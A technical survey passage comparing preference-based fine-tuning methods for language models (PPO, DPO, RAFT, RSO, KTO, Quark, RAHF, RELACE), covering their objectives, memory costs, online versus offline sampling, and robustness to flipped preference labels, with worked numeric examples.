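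When a language model writes a single answer, luck mostly affects how the answer is judged. An annotator may approve a bad answer by mistake, or the model may guess the right option in a multiple-choice question, and relabeling then marks the answer as "good" or "correct". An agent's success can also depend on a website or tool that behaves unpredictably, and its runs have more steps where chance can affect the result.

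### Why RL can win when the targets coincide

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions, the optimisation is exact, and the policy network can represent the solution. The result holds for any number of preference pairs. A reward model can only lose information about the annotators' choices, and sampling from the policy adds no human judgements. Yet methods that sample during training usually outperform purely offline ones.

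To find out why, they trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used DPO with the same settings throughout. The offline version trained on the human preference pairs. For the online version, a reward model trained on those same pairs ranked 25 fresh summaries of each post, and the best and worst became a new pair. According to GPT-4o, the online version's win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, whether training used all the preference data or a small part of it. An online round also improved a policy that had already had offline DPO training. Swamy and colleagues then examined five possible explanations:

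| Explanation | Their objection |
|---|---|
| Fresh samples are more informative | The reward model that labels them learned only from the original pairs |
| Offline training controls drift from the reference model less well | The gap remained when both versions used the same regulariser |
| Fresh samples make optimisation easier | Nearly tripling the data with extra prompts hardly raised the win rate |
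| Reward models make better use of varied data | An online round still helped when all the training summaries came from one SFT model |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | They were also more accurate on familiar kinds of answers, which itself needs explaining |

These objections don't rule the explanations out, as Swamy and colleagues acknowledge, but none seems to account for the whole gap.

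One proposed explanation for why RL can outperform DPO is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. A reward model only has to score the finished text, while a policy has to choose the first word with everything that might follow in mind. DPO's implicit reward has the same difficulty because it is made up of the policy's token probabilities. If networks need fewer examples to learn simpler functions, the reward model will find a fairly simple reward. RL then has to search only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, while DPO has to search all policies.

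One piece of direct evidence is that reward models much smaller than the policy were about as good at picking the best of several summaries as models of the policy's size. If the explanation is right, the gap should also disappear when writing a summary is as easy as judging one. For two-word summaries, an online round added only about one point to the offline policy's win rate. It added nothing when the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with a reference summary. A perfect judge of that overlap would need to know the reference summary, and could therefore write a perfect summary by copying it.

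The gap should also vanish with unlimited data, but it showed no sign of narrowing as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues infer that the available data fall far short of what training a policy requires. They may be right, but in that case the prediction about unlimited data remains untested.

Razin and colleagues dispute part of the explanation. They prove that an implicit reward model can score every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With δ at 0.3 and β at 0.1, that factor is about 20. If the reference model generates a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the trained model could distinguish correct from incorrect answers perfectly and still generate a correct one only about once in 50 million attempts. Their experiment with routes through a network, described earlier, produced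 such a model.

Razin and colleagues attribute the weakness of implicit rewards to their reliance on particular tokens. This could also explain both cases in which the gap disappeared. Two-word summaries leave little room for paraphrase, and ROUGE-L scores depend on matching particular words, so relying on tokens would do less harm in both. However, Razin and colleagues measured how well models rank answers, while Swamy and colleagues were mainly explaining how well models write them, so both explanations could be partly right.

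Shi and colleagues give theoretical support for the idea that a simple reward takes less data to learn. They construct a task with d features, only k of which affect the reward. With n samples, DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n, while a reward model trained with a method that favors sparse solutions can reach roughly k · log d/n. For 1,000 features of which 10 matter, and ignoring constants, these rates are 1,000/n and 69/n. The advantage requires both a sparse reward and such a training method.

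Swamy and colleagues expect a wider gap on tasks that need long-range planning, such as agent tasks and multi-turn conversations, but their experiments covered only summarisation. They also didn't test hindsight relabeling, but their argument should apply to it on a fixed dataset, where it fits a policy directly, as DPO does.

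## Methods that belong to two families or to none

RAFT and some other methods fit none of the three families neatly. Working out why they don't fit shows which separate decisions each family's name combines.

### RAFT and RSO: a reward model without reinforcement learning

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) samples K answers to each prompt, trains the policy with SFT on the one that a reward model scores highest, and repeats these steps until the reward stops rising.

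In the three-answer example from the previous section, the reference model writes A, B and C 20, 50 and 30 per cent of the time, and their rewards are 2.2, 0 and −2.2. The best of four samples is A 59 per cent of the time, B 40 per cent and C 1 per cent. If a policy learned these proportions perfectly, the best of four samples in the next cycle would be A 97 per cent of the time.

These figures would be the same if A's reward were only 0.1, because RAFT uses the scores only to find the best answer. Dong and colleagues consider this insensitivity to scale an advantage over PPO. But the basic method doesn't stop the policy from eventually putting all its probability on whatever the reward model scores highest, so Dong and colleagues offer an optional KL penalty, which subtracts β · log(π/π_ref) from each score before ranking.

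Like reinforcement learning methods, RAFT uses a reward model and fresh samples, and its stated objective is to maximise expected reward. But it trains the model by supervised fine-tuning, so sampling, scoring and training can run separately, with only one network in memory at a time.

Statistical rejection sampling optimisation (RSO) combines a reward model with a contrastive loss. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization*, start from a statistical objection to DPO. Its loss estimates the optimal policy π\*, and the best data for that estimate would be pairs of answers sampled from π\* itself. DPO's pairs usually come from other models. (This is Tianqi Liu's team at Google, not the team behind the three-way division.)

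Their remedy is to approximate samples from π\*. They first train an 11-billion-parameter ranking model on human comparisons. An answer's reward r is the log-odds that this model prefers it to a baseline answer, which is also how the three-answer example defined its rewards. The SFT model then writes candidates, and the algorithm accepts each one with probability

exp( (r − r_max)/β )

where r_max is the highest reward among the candidates. With β at 1, the algorithm always accepts A, accepts B one time in nine and accepts C one time in 81. Since the SFT model writes B and C more often than A, the accepted answers are 77 per cent A, 21 per cent B and 1 per cent C, which is the target of RL and DPO. (The published algorithm also refuses duplicates, which the example ignores.) The ranking model then labels pairs of accepted answers, and the policy trains on them with DPO's loss or a hinge loss.

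The algorithm accepts everything the SFT model generates when β is very large, and only the top-scoring answer, as RAFT does, when β is near zero. In the experiments, the SFT model generated 64 candidates for each prompt and the algorithm kept eight.

Tianqi Liu and colleagues tested three losses with each of three sources of pairs: the human dataset, ordinary SFT samples, and samples accepted by RSO. They report that RSO beat both DPO and SLiC on Reddit summaries and assistant dialogue, as judged by a reward model, a language model and human raters. RSO is an offline method because it does all its sampling before training, but its data resemble what a well-trained policy would write.

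### Online DPO and contrastive rewards

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo et al., 2024) describes an online DPO method. The policy writes two answers to a prompt, another language model chooses the better one, and a contrastive loss such as DPO's updates the policy, which then writes the next pair. Guo and colleagues train no reward model, and they can change which answers the judge favours by rewriting its instructions. Swamy's team also ran online DPO experiments but used a trained reward model to pick the pairs, so the term "online DPO" covers methods with and without a reward model.

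In *Direct Advantage Regression*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue that a choice between two answers discards detail that an AI judge could supply. They instead ask the judge to score answers, then use the scores to weight those answers in supervised fine-tuning. In their tests, AI scores agreed with people more than AI choices did, and the resulting models outperformed those trained with Guo's method or with online RLHF. Guo's method also uses online AI feedback, but it trains the model on the contrast between two answers rather than by weighted imitation.

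Reinforcement learning can also contrast answers. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sample several answers to each prompt from the SFT model before PPO begins. During PPO, they subtract the average reward of those answers from the reward of each new answer to the same prompt. RLOO also subtracts an average reward, but computes it from other answers sampled from the current policy.

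Subtracting the same amount from the reward for every answer to a prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, so any benefit must come from the training process. The method beat ordinary PPO by between 6 and 28 points on four sets of prompts. GPT-4 judged the comparisons, and people decided the cases where its verdict was inconsistent or a tie. PPO's value network should already account for how easy it is to earn reward on a given prompt, so the gain may mean that it did this badly.

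### KTO: one answer and a label

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer gives a contrastive loss no second answer to compare. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such labels. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation takes its name from the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point. In KTO, this point is the policy's current divergence from the reference model:

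z₀ = KL(π ‖ π_ref)

With r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ), the loss for one answer is

λ_D · [ 1 − σ( β(r − z₀) ) ] if the label is "desirable"

λ_U · [ 1 − σ( β(z₀ − r) ) ] if the label is "undesirable"

The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers compensate when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose both weights are 1, β is 0.1 and the reference point z₀ is 0.5. A desirable answer with a log-ratio of +2 lies 1.5 above the reference point and has a loss of 0.46. An undesirable answer with a log-ratio of −1 lies 1.5 below it and has the same loss. The pair in the DPO example has the same log-ratios, but here the two answers could belong to different prompts.

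KTO thus compares each answer's log-ratio with z₀, the policy's average drift from the reference model. If training makes a good answer more likely only by moving the whole policy away from the reference model, z₀ rises as well and the loss hardly improves. Computing z₀ exactly would require sampling from the policy. Ethayarajh and colleagues instead pair each prompt in a batch with the answer to another prompt, average the log-ratios of these pairs, and replace a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased but takes little compute.

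KTO also gives difficult examples less weight than DPO does. With β at 0.1, a pair whose log-ratios are 30 apart in the wrong direction gets 95 per cent of the maximum weight in DPO. A desirable answer 30 below KTO's reference point gets 18 per cent of the maximum. The low weight protects the policy if the label is wrong, but if the label is right, KTO may fail to learn from the example. Ethayarajh and colleagues therefore expect DPO to do better on pairs with little noise and few contradictions, and KTO on messier data.

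KTO's developers compared it with DPO by splitting each preference pair into a desirable and an undesirable answer. When they trained the same SFT model on UltraFeedback, it scored 53.5 per cent on GSM8K's arithmetic problems with KTO and 40.0 with DPO. KTO still reached 50.0 when it used only one answer from each pair, so its advantage did not depend on having both. On another dataset, Mistral 7B trained with KTO on one answer per prompt won 63.1 per cent of comparisons with the SFT targets, against 60.0 for DPO trained on all the pairs. The margins of error overlap, but KTO used 72 per cent less data. Later work still uses KTO's loss, including *MR-Align* (2025), which builds on it to make reasoning models more factual.

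In another experiment in the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues ran PPO's clipped objective on a fixed preference dataset, without the reward model and fresh samples that reinforcement learning usually uses. They assigned a reward of +1 to every preferred answer and −1 to every dispreferred one. They concede that calling this PPO is "somewhat imprecise". The method performed as well as DPO on every model except the 30-billion-parameter Llama, but it was sensitive to its settings.

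### Quark: a reward turned into a token

Quark has features of both reinforcement learning and hindsight relabeling. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, begin with texts sampled from a language model and scored by a reward function. They sort the texts by score into five equal groups, each with its own control token, and train the model to predict every text after its group's token. The model then writes new texts after the token for the top group, and these join the collection before the next sorting. For a text in group k, training maximises

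log π(y | x, token k) − β · Σₜ KL( π_ref ‖ π )

The penalty sums, over every position in the text, the divergence from the reference model's full next-token distribution to the policy's. PPO's penalty measures the divergence in the opposite direction.

Lu and colleagues call Quark an online, off-policy reinforcement-learning algorithm. It optimises a reward, collects fresh samples and limits drift from the initial model. But the main term of its loss is the conditional imitation used in hindsight relabeling, with equal weight for good and bad texts. The labels are also relative, because Quark assigns them by sorting the texts by reward. A text in the top group can drop to a lower one as the collection improves.

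Quark's rewards were automatic scores, not human preferences. In the main test, Google's Perspective API scored the toxicity of GPT-2-large's text for both the reward and the evaluation. Before training, at least one of 25 continuations was toxic for 52.0 per cent of prompts, compared with 4.4 per cent after PPO and 3.5 per cent after Quark. Human raters found no difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO on these prompts, but judged Quark's text more fluent in 28 per cent of comparisons and PPO's in 18 per cent.

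### RAHF: training on activations

Representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF) is the method for which Wenhao Liu and colleagues drew up the three-way division. It has three steps.

1. **Teach the model the difference between good and bad answers.** One variant trains a single model to write preferred answers after a favourable instruction and dispreferred answers after an unfavourable one. The other trains two models with SFT, one on each kind of answer.
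2. **Record the difference in activations.** The same question and answer pass through the model under both instructions, or through both models. At selected layers, subtracting the "bad" hidden vectors from the "good" ones gives a difference v for each token.
3. **Train an adapter.** An adapter is a small set of extra parameters added to a model. Training adjusts it until the base model's hidden vectors have shifted by α · v, where α sets the strength of the shift.

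The single-model variant uses a loss based on HIR's. For each example, it adds an SFT term to

−log( π(y | p, q) / ( π(y | p, q) + π(y | p\*, q) ) )

where p is the instruction that matches the answer, p\* is the opposite instruction and q is the question. HIR's contrastive term can penalise an answer for also being correct for another question in the batch. RAHF avoids this by changing only the instruction.

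The first step is hindsight relabeling or SFT, depending on the variant. The last step belongs to none of the three families, because its loss is the distance between two sets of hidden vectors and includes no reward or answer probability.

Unlike ordinary hindsight relabeling, the subtraction also uses the contrast between "good" and "bad". It loosely resembles the ratio of probabilities in the previous section, but the resulting policy is not guaranteed to approach the target of RL and DPO.

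### RELACE and self-distillation: rereading an answer with more information

In a long agent task, GRPO gives every action in a run the same advantage, so a useful step in a failed run counts as a mistake. *RELACE* (Chakrabarti and Indurthi, 2026) uses hindsight to divide the credit more finely. After the run ends, the same model that took the actions computes each action's likelihood twice, once from the original context and once with the final outcome added. The ratio of the two likelihoods, adjusted for the action's length, measures how much more plausible the action looks in hindsight.

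Suppose a successful run has three actions:

| Action | Original score | Score with outcome | Ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open the fridge | 0.30 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 1.16 |
| Look at the sofa | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.48 |
| Take the apple | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.35 |

The weight is the ratio divided by the run's average ratio, and RELACE clips extreme values. It multiplies the run's discounted reward by this weight, compares the result with those of other actions taken from the same observed state, and adds the outcome to GRPO's advantage for the whole run. But if a failed run has a reward of zero, all its weighted rewards are zero, so the ratios can't separate its good steps from its bad ones.

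The ratio matters because some actions are likely whatever the outcome. HCAPO, an earlier 2026 method, uses only the score computed with the outcome, so a routine action can receive a lot of credit. Chakrabarti and Indurthi caution that their weights measure an action's relevance to the outcome, not whether the action caused it.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, RELACE completed 96.4 per cent of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, 9.4 percentage points more than HCAPO and 3.6 more than the best competing method. The competitors' figures came from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain some of RELACE's lead. The rewards measured task success, not human preferences.

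RELACE resembles hindsight relabeling because it adds information to the prompt after the fact. But it never trains the model on the altered prompt, and it uses GRPO's update.

Self-distillation policy optimisation, also from 2026, has the model reread an answer in a similar way but uses the resulting probabilities as a training target. Suppose a policy gives "4" a probability of 0.6 and divides by 4 where it should divide by 2. With a comment about the error in its prompt, the same model might give "4" a probability of only 0.05. Training then moves the policy's probabilities without the comment towards those with it. The model itself converts the text feedback into a separate signal for each token.

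### Four separate choices

These methods show that four decisions grouped under each family name can be made separately: where the answers come from, whether there is a reward model, what the loss compares, and whether the judgement enters as a number, an ordering or text. Tayal and colleagues order methods by how much of a verbal judgement they keep, which mainly concerns the last decision. The table describes each method's main form. "Fresh" answers are those the policy generates during training.

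| Method | Answers | Reward model? | What the loss compares | Judgement enters as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Fresh | Yes | An answer's reward with the value network's prediction | Number |
| NLPO (Ramamurthy's team) | Fresh | Mostly automatic metrics | The same | Number |
| DPO | Fixed dataset | No | Two answers | Ordering |
| SLiC-HF | Fixed dataset, or samples drawn before training | Only to rank samples | Two answers | Ordering |
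| RRHF | Several sources, usually before training | In the main experiments | Two or more answers | Ordering |
| HIR | Fresh | No, a script checks answers | One answer under several prompts | Text |
| Chain of Hindsight | Fixed dataset | No | Nothing directly; both answers share a sequence | Text |
| RAFT | Fresh | Yes | Nothing; it imitates the best answer | Ordering |
| RSO | Samples drawn and filtered before training | Yes | Two answers | Ordering |
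| Online DPO (Guo's team) | Fresh | No, a language model judges | Two answers | Ordering |
| Direct advantage regression | Fresh | No, a language model gives scores | Nothing directly; it weights imitation | Number |
| PPO with contrastive rewards | Fresh | Yes | An answer's reward with that of SFT answers | Number |
| KTO | Fixed dataset | No | One answer with the policy's average drift | Good-or-bad label |
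| Quark | Fresh and earlier samples | A classifier or similar scorer | Nothing directly; it imitates after a token | Text (a token) |
| RAHF, single model | Fixed dataset | No | One answer under opposite instructions, then activations | Text |
| RELACE | Fresh | No, the task supplies the reward | Weighted returns of actions from the same state | Number |
| Self-distillation | Fresh | No | Token probabilities with and without feedback | Text |

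Even the seven works that define the families don't fit neatly into them. HIR samples new answers, as InstructGPT does, while Chain of Hindsight trains on fixed preference data, as DPO does. KTO's label doesn't quite fit the last column, since it could just as well be written as +1 or −1, or as a word in a prompt.

The choices are not completely independent. Newly generated answers have no labels, so a method that uses them needs a judge available during training. It is also easier to turn scores into rankings than the reverse, because rankings contain less information. RAFT and Quark rank answers by sorting their scores, but recovering scores from rankings requires an assumption such as the Bradley–Terry model.

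PPO and DPO usually differ in all four columns as developers run them, so a gap between their results doesn't show which difference caused it. Tianqi Liu's team avoided part of this problem by testing each loss with each source of pairs. Swamy's team also avoided part of it, by keeping DPO's loss but replacing its fixed pairs with fresh ones.

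## Cost, noise and performance: the usual claims tested

Wenhao Liu and colleagues divide the field into three families. They also trained models with one method from each family, using the same data, as baselines for RAHF. The results contradict their statement that reward-free methods perform worse than reinforcement learning.

### One experiment with all three families

The team fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA2-7B on HH-RLHF. They then trained the resulting model further on UltraFeedback with PPO, DPO and HIR, and with plain SFT on the preferred answers. GPT-4 judged the results on two benchmarks. On AlpacaEval, it chose between each model's answers to 805 prompts and those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. On MT-Bench, it gave scores out of 10 to the replies in 80 two-turn conversations.

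| Training | AlpacaEval, win rate (%) | MT-Bench, average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on preferred answers | 73.5 | 4.77 |
| HIR | 61.8 | 4.54 |
| PPO | 44.7 | 4.78 |
| DPO | 83.7 | 5.68 |

DPO beat PPO by 39 points on AlpacaEval and by 0.9 on MT-Bench. HIR also beat PPO on AlpacaEval but scored slightly lower on MT-Bench. Human judges compared these models only with RAHF, but their verdicts suggest the same order as AlpacaEval. The dual-model version of RAHF won 88 per cent of its comparisons with PPO, 74 per cent with HIR and 35 per cent with DPO. The methods scored about the same on six tests of knowledge and reasoning, with averages of 55.4 for HIR, 56.2 for PPO and 56.5 for DPO.

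DPO had an advantage, however. It presumably started from the model already fine-tuned on the preferred answers, since that was its reference model, while PPO started from the base model. That fine-tuned model alone beat PPO by 29 points on AlpacaEval. DPO beat the fine-tuned model by 10 points on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on MT-Bench, which is a better measure of what the DPO loss contributed.

Liu and colleagues list only one PPO configuration, with a batch size of 64 and a KL coefficient of 0.2. PPO's two scores are also hard to reconcile, since the PPO model matched the SFT model on MT-Bench but fell far behind it on AlpacaEval. Answer length may explain part of the difference, because this version of AlpacaEval doesn't correct for GPT-4's preference for long answers. In one printed example, the PPO model wrote a single paragraph, while the DPO and HIR models wrote long lists.

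HIR scored lower on both benchmarks than SFT on the preferred answers. In theory the two have the same target, so also training on the rejected answers brought no visible benefit here. The team also trained Mistral 7B, but not with PPO or HIR, so the three-way result comes from one base model and one preference dataset.

The closest later test is in the KTO paper, where Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters using conditional SFT, SLiC, DPO and their offline variant of PPO. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with the texts used as SFT targets. DPO and offline PPO did at least as well as conditional SFT and SLiC at every size, but the gap was statistically significant only at 13 billion parameters and above. Offline PPO doesn't sample answers during training, so the experiment compares hindsight labels with contrastive losses but doesn't test ordinary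 reinforcement learning.

Few direct comparisons include a hindsight method. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, lists the baselines used in each method's original paper. These include conditional SFT, a hindsight method, for KTO, but no hindsight method for DPO or SLiC-HF. Most of the direct evidence on the usual claims therefore concerns PPO and DPO.

### What reinforcement learning costs

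PPO is expensive because it keeps up to four networks in memory and has to generate answers during training, as *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) points out. Raheja and Pochhi advise using PPO only when the budget covers four to eight times the training cost, presumably that of DPO.

How much memory the extra networks need depends on their size. In a common set-up (the Adam optimiser with mixed-precision arithmetic), a network in training takes about 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one about 2. If every network has 7 billion parameters, the totals are:

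| Method | Networks in training | Frozen networks | Memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value network | Reference model, reward model | 252 |
| RLOO or GRPO with a reward model | Policy | Reference model, reward model | 140 |
| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 |

By these rough figures, which leave out the memory for intermediate results and for generating text, the value network accounts for most of PPO's extra memory, so RLOO and GRPO avoid most of it. Using a small value network would also reduce it. In InstructGPT's largest run, where the value network and reward model were much smaller than the policy, PPO needed only about 3 per cent more memory than DPO would have, by the same calculation.

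Generating answers still takes time. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts two models for both GRPO and DPO, but rates GRPO's computing needs as high and DPO's as low. These ratings are qualitative, not measured. The GRPO count leaves out a reward model, which is reasonable for tasks with an answer checker. Hindsight training can keep only the policy in memory, but HIR, like PPO, has to sample answers.

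The evidence on instability is more detailed. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, added three techniques to PPO one at a time. The first, advantage normalisation, rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The second is a larger batch. The third lets the reference model slowly follow the policy, as a moving average of the policy's parameters.

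The first column of results shows the average score that a separate reward model gave a 7-billion-parameter chat model. The other columns show the percentage of programming problems that a 34-billion-parameter model solved within five attempts on APPS and within a thousand on CodeContests.

| Training | HH-RLHF, reward | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition level | CodeContests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
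| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 3.9 | 12.0 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 | 1.1 | 7.7 |
| With advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 4.6 | 15.4 |
| With a large batch as well | 0.716 | 42.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| With a moving reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4 | 9.1 | 21.4 |

In dialogue, basic PPO achieved over 90% of the final gain over SFT. In programming, it made the model much worse, and adding the three techniques turned that loss into a gain. PPO therefore deserves its reputation for instability more on some tasks than on others. Wenhao Liu's team also used a batch size of 64, but the dialogue column suggests that this alone doesn't explain their poor PPO result.

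DPO can fail as well. In *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (September 2026), a model must give its output in a fixed format. When β was low, the DPO model often broke the format, while the GRPO model always kept to it, even with no KL penalty. However, GRPO training penalised this error directly, with a reward of −1 for any answer in the wrong format. The result is better evidence that checking the model's new answers during training helps in one narrow task than that reinforcement learning is stable in general.

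### PPO against DPO

With their improved PPO, Xu and colleagues compared five methods on HH-RLHF, starting from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. One of them was PRO, a ranking loss from *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* (2023). Another was iterative DPO, in which the model writes new answers, a reward model labels them, and DPO trains on the new pairs before the next round. A reward model not used in training scored the results, and GPT-4 compared them with the SFT model's answers:

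| Method | Reward | Preferred to SFT (%) | Tie (%) | SFT preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 0.523 | 29 | 37 | 34 |
| PRO | 0.529 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| DPO | 0.611 | 53 | 31 | 16 |
| Iterative DPO | 0.678 | 54 | 33 | 13 |
| PPO | 0.718 | 58 | 29 | 13 |

In direct comparisons, GPT-4 preferred PPO in 42 per cent of cases and DPO in 30 per cent. Against iterative DPO, PPO was preferred by 36 per cent to 28. The remaining cases were ties. PPO's lead was modest, but it reversed the order that Wenhao Liu's team had found.

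The gap was much wider in programming. In the main CodeContests test, a model could submit ten programs per problem, chosen from a thousand. The SFT model solved 15.2 per cent of the problems, PPO 22.4, iterative DPO 3.2 and DPO none. The DPO model had begun to write meaningless fragments of code. Its training run seems to have collapsed, so its score is weak evidence of how a better-tuned DPO would have done. It was also trained on pairs of correct and incorrect programs from the dataset rather than on programs it had written itself. PPO's advantage depended on the model's size. On the introductory APPS problems, PPO scored slightly below SFT with 7 billion parameters (29.4 per cent against 30.0) but well above it with 34 billion.

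These programming experiments used tests of correctness, not human preferences. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) provide broader evidence on preference data in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained a 13-billion-parameter version of TÜLU 2, an open model based on Llama 2. They gave DPO and PPO's reward model the same pairs from each of five datasets, then averaged the results over 11 benchmarks. The SFT model they started from scored 56.8.

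| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO outperformed DPO with every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. Switching DPO from Chatbot Arena data to UltraFeedback added 6.3 points, about nine times as much. By category, PPO led by an average of 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness. PPO models were far more likely to write out their reasoning on math problems, which Ivison and colleagues suggest may explain the gain in reasoning.

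In this work, PPO's lead over DPO was as large on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, as on Chatbot Arena, the worst. The results therefore don't support Raheja and Pochhi's claim, for which they cite this work, that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good.

Both papers are from 2024 and used models from 2023. They support a small advantage for well-tuned PPO in general use, but the systems they compare differ in more than the algorithm, since PPO trained on answers generated during training while DPO used a fixed set.

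### Fresh answers with the same loss

Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used the IPO loss for both online and offline training to isolate the effect of fresh answers. In place of human raters, they used an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model to relabel the answer pairs in four datasets, covering Reddit summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

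The offline policies trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online policies, the team first trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs. The policy then wrote two answers at a time, the smaller model picked the better one, and the IPO loss updated the policy. The golden model judged the final results.

At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, the online policies generally won more comparisons than the offline policies, and their best results were better on all four datasets. The lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Tuning can't explain this lead, because the team tried many settings for the offline policies and only one for the online policies.

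They then tested several possible causes. If the online policies did better because they had seen more varied answers, an offline policy trained on those same answers should catch up. The team saved every pair from an online run, shuffled them and trained an offline policy on them. This helped little, except on the general chat data. Training on the pairs in their original order would reproduce the online run. Light shuffling did no harm, but heavy shuffling made the results much worse, so the answers evidently need to suit the policy at roughly the time it trains on them.

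Training on better answers didn't close the gap either. The team used the finished online policies to generate both answers in every pair, and the golden model chose between them. An offline policy trained on these pairs improved only slightly on the SFT model, even though the answers came from a much stronger policy. Pairs that resembled the SFT model's own answers were more useful. This makes sense if preference training works mainly by adjusting how the policy chooses between answers it is already likely to give.

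When used to rank the pairs in the dataset, offline policies were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time and online policies less than half the time. Yet the online policies wrote better answers, so poor judgement does not explain the gap between them either. A gap also remained with larger policies and with a loss closer to SFT.

Both sides used a contrastive loss, so these results are evidence for training on fresh answers, but not for PPO in particular. Xu and colleagues' dialogue results agree: iterative DPO closed nearly two thirds of the reward gap between DPO and PPO. Swamy's team later found a similar benefit when they gave DPO fresh summaries. In programming, however, DPO still performed poorly with fresh answers. Tang and colleagues also caution that they did not use state-of-the-art models, and most of their policies had 770 million parameters.

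Their experiments did not include hindsight relabeling. The best evidence there is Luo's feedback-conditional policy, which roughly matched GRPO only after its online stage.

### Wrong labels

*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) repeats the common claim that a separate reward model smooths out noisy labels. The claim is plausible, but it isn't obviously true, because the reward model and DPO fit the same labels with the same loss.

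Suppose a share ε of the labels is flipped at random. An answer that should win with probability p then wins in the data with probability

p′ = (1 − ε) · p + ε · (1 − p)

In the earlier three-answer example, the judge approved of A, B and C 90, 50 and 10 per cent of the time. If one label in five is wrong, the data show 74, 50 and 26 per cent. Assuming unlimited data and β = 1, the methods' targets change as follows:

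| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL and DPO, correct labels | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| RL and DPO, 20 per cent flipped | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Hindsight relabeling, correct labels | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Hindsight relabeling, 20 per cent flipped | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.16 |

Randomly flipped preference labels shrink the reward gap between the good answer and the bad one but don't reverse their order. In both RL and DPO, the gap falls from 2.2 to 1.05, which has about the same effect as doubling β. Any protection from a reward model must therefore come from finite data and imperfect training. A reward model that underfits may not learn some of the errors. DPO also raises the relative probability of the text wrongly marked as better, while in RL the error only changes a score.

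Developers can correct the DPO loss itself. Let m be the margin between the implicit rewards of the two answers, and let ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) be the usual loss. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, aims for a preference probability of 1 − ε instead of 1:

(1 − ε) · ℓ(m) + ε · ℓ(−m)

With ε at 0.2, this loss is lowest at a margin of 1.39, so the margin no longer grows without limit. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) introduces a different correction, rDPO:

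( (1 − ε) · ℓ(m) − ε · ℓ(−m) ) / (1 − 2ε)

Averaged over random label flips, rDPO's loss equals DPO's ordinary loss on correct labels. With a margin of 0.3 and a flip rate ε of 0.2, rDPO's loss is 0.45 for a correctly labelled pair and 0.95 for a flipped one. Weighting these by 80 and 20 per cent gives 0.55, which is DPO's loss on the correct label. rDPO needs an estimate of ε, and its correction can also be applied to a reward model.

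Experiments have produced different results on how much flipped labels harm performance. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024), DPO's win rate on a planning task fell only from 83.0 to 79.6 per cent as the share of flipped labels rose from 10 to 30 per cent, compared with 47.7 per cent for the SFT model. A version of cDPO did worse than DPO at every noise level, with a win rate of 70.6 per cent when 30 per cent of labels were flipped.

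Other results are less reassuring. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) reports that DPO and SimPO deteriorated rapidly when preference labels were flipped, while cDPO and rDPO were moderately resilient. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that DPO was highly sensitive to flips in a safety dataset and that cDPO and rDPO only slowed the decline. The damage from flipped labels evidently depends on the task and on how performance is measured.

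Newer methods try to identify which labels are wrong. In October 2026, *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* reported that its method, trained with some labels flipped, beat DPO trained on the original labels. Its win rate was 53.4 per cent with 10 per cent of labels flipped, 53.7 with 20 and 55.1 with 30. More noise should not make a model better, so the method probably does something besides undoing the flips. The policy had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a reward model was used to score the responses.

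The "clean" data in these tests may already contain many errors. *PLC-DPO* (2026) found that an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9 per cent of unaltered labels in UltraFeedback, although not every disagreement is a mistake.

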